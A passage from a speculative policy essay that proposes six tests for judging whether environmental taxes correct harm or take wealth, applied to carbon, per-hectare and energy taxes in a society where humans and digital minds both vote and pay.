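Actual compensation can be expensive enough to change the decision. In 2000, 189 people from 23 households moved voluntarily out of Korup National Park in Cameroon. According to Curran and colleagues, the move cost about $22,000 per household, in a country where average income was about $2,200 a year. Too little money was left to move the other five villages on the list, so they stayed. If the planners had only needed to show that someone could pay compensation, they might have moved all six villages.

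Respect for property can be compatible with conservation. Brockington and Igoe describe eight South African cases in which communities won back land they had lost to protected areas, then leased it back to the conservation authorities and shared the benefits.

### Correcting harm or taking wealth

A sincere environmental motive doesn't make a taking fair, so it seems better to judge a footprint tax by its design. Six tests can help distinguish a tax that corrects harm from one that takes wealth.

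The tax rate should match the measured damage. Honest estimates of that damage differ, so a legislature should have some leeway. If researchers put the harm from a kilowatt-hour at between two and six cents, a six-cent tax is defensible but a forty-cent tax isn't. The people who estimate the harm shouldn't gain from a high estimate.

An environmental tax should also charge the same for equal harm, whoever causes it. A tax on methane from cattle but not from the gas wells that supply a data centre would fail that test, even if its supporters proved that cattle warm the planet.

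A third test is whether the law counts the harms that digital minds cause and suffer. Making the hardware for a petaflop mind causes about 0.44 tonnes of emissions a year, by Google's figures, which would cost $44 at $100 a tonne. A tax on only the mind's electricity would miss these emissions. The law should also count harm to digital minds, such as higher cooling costs for their computers if the climate gets hotter.

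The law should exempt subsistence use from the tax or compensate people for what they pay on it. They must actually receive the money, whereas the Kaldor–Hicks test requires only that they could be compensated. This protection should cover both a human's food and the electricity that keeps an existing digital mind running.

Those who set the tax rate shouldn't profit from raising it. A legislature could let an independent body set the rate, or fix in advance the share of revenue each group receives. A majority might still be able to replace the body or change the shares.

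Finally, the majority should be willing to accept the same rule if it bore the cost. In the earlier voting model, a voter wanted a tax equal to the damage, plus an amount that depended on how far their energy use fell below the average. Someone who didn't know which mind they would be would expect to use the average amount. The extra amount would then be zero, so they would choose the corrective tax. Fear of being poor would be a reason to tax income or wealth instead.

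There is some reason to hope that voters would accept rules that cost them money. Good Good Good, a news site, reports majority support for a global carbon tax in a survey of 20 countries, 12 of them rich. Under the tax, everyone in the world would receive about $30 a month, and people with above-average carbon footprints would lose money overall. Support might be lower if people actually had to pay the tax.

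### Three invented taxes

If a tonne of emissions did $100 of harm, a carbon tax could charge $100 a tonne on all emissions, including those from chip factories. The average human would pay $650 a year and receive a $250 dividend, enough to cover the tax on even the highest estimate of food emissions. A petaflop mind running on the clean power Google buys would pay $150 and receive nothing. The rest of the revenue would pay for flood defences and other protection against climate damage.

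This tax does well on most of the tests. Digital voters would get no cash from raising it, although they might benefit from flood defences around their data centres. But a digital mind that earns barely enough to run, or a poor human with high heating bills, would need more help than the dividend provides. The creators of new digital minds should have to post a bond so that they can't multiply the claims. If humans set the rate and kept all the revenue, the same carbon tax would fail, because they could profit by overcharging digital minds.

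Suppose a government introduces the earlier flat tax of $500 per hectare to protect nature. If food prices rise enough to cover it, each human pays $300 a year and each petaflop mind about $6. If there are five digital minds for each human and the revenue is returned as an equal dividend, every human and digital mind receives about $55. After the dividend, each human loses about $245 a year and each digital mind gains about $49.

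The charge would be the same for a hectare of newly cleared rainforest that does $3,000 of harm a year and a hectare of old pasture that does $50. The charge might still help nature by stopping farms from expanding, as protected areas have done in Ethiopia. But a tax on clearing forests could do much of that good without making food from harmless farms more expensive. If digital voters wouldn't accept a flat annual tax on every chip, regardless of how much harm each chip did, they shouldn't impose a flat tax on farmland.

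The energy tax from the earlier voting example is harder to justify on environmental grounds. Digital voters wanted to charge 38.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, although each kilowatt-hour did only four cents of harm. The average human would cut their energy use from 2,500 watts to about 515, roughly half of the 1,000 that a body was assumed to need. They would pay $1,740 a year in tax and get about $24 back, but only $181 of the tax would match the harm. The same rate would also apply to coal and solar power, so equal amounts of harm wouldn't be taxed equally.

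| Test | Carbon tax with a human dividend | Flat tax per hectare | High energy tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate matches damage | Yes | No | No |
| Equal harm costs the same | Yes | No | No |
| Harms on the digital side count | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Subsistence is safe | Only for humans' food | No | No |
| Rate-setters don't profit | Yes | No | No |
| Majority would accept it if it paid | Probably | No | No |

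A tax that fails these tests isn't necessarily wrong. If digital minds were shutting down because they couldn't afford electricity, they might have a good claim to some human wealth. But their supporters would have to argue openly for redistribution, and explain why the tax should depend on how much farmland a person's food takes rather than on how rich the person is.

### When a justified tax ruins someone

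Even a tax that passes all six tests can ruin people financially. Suppose the government has added the extra protection the carbon tax needed, and a rancher with 200 cattle has to pay the tax. If each animal emits six tonnes a year, like the average Danish cow, the rancher owes $120,000 a year. The ranch earned $60,000 a year before the tax, and the rancher can't raise prices because customers would buy other food. The rancher has to close the business and may lose the family home to the bank. The dividend and public assistance cover the family's basic needs, but they don't replace the lifetime of savings and work that the rancher has lost.

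The herd did twice as much harm as it earned in profit, so the rancher had no right to keep imposing that harm on others without paying for it. But the rancher bought the cattle when the law allowed it, perhaps with government encouragement, which seems a good reason to offer compensation for a limited time. An exemption would be worse because the harm would continue.

At a 4% return, ten years of lost profit is worth about $487,000 today, and the harm avoided over those years is worth about $973,000. The people who benefit could replace all the lost profit for ten years and still keep half of their gain. Brockington and Wilkie ask whether such payments in conservation should be made all at once or yearly, on condition that people don't return to the land. For the rancher, yearly payments that stop if the cattle come back would make sense. Someone who bought a herd after the government announced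 the tax would have a much weaker claim to compensation.

Financially ruining humans on a large scale would be harder to justify, even if the damage were real. Suppose each tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of harm to humans and also raises the cooling costs of a trillion digital minds by about two-billionths of a dollar each. Those cooling costs total roughly $1,900, so the full harm is about $2,000 a tonne. The average human's carbon tax then rises from $650 to $13,000 a year, and a dividend that covers the tax on food emissions rises to $5,000. The earlier human with $500,000 in savings and $18,000 of other spending would run out of money in about 37 years if they couldn't reduce their emissions.

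Each part of that tax would match a real cost, but most of the victims would have been created after people knew the climate was warming. Coase's objection to smoke taxes would also apply. If digital minds could move their data centres somewhere colder for less than the extra cooling would cost, it would be unreasonable to charge humans the whole $1,900. And if a company built a million new minds in a hot desert, it should pay for at least part of the extra cooling.
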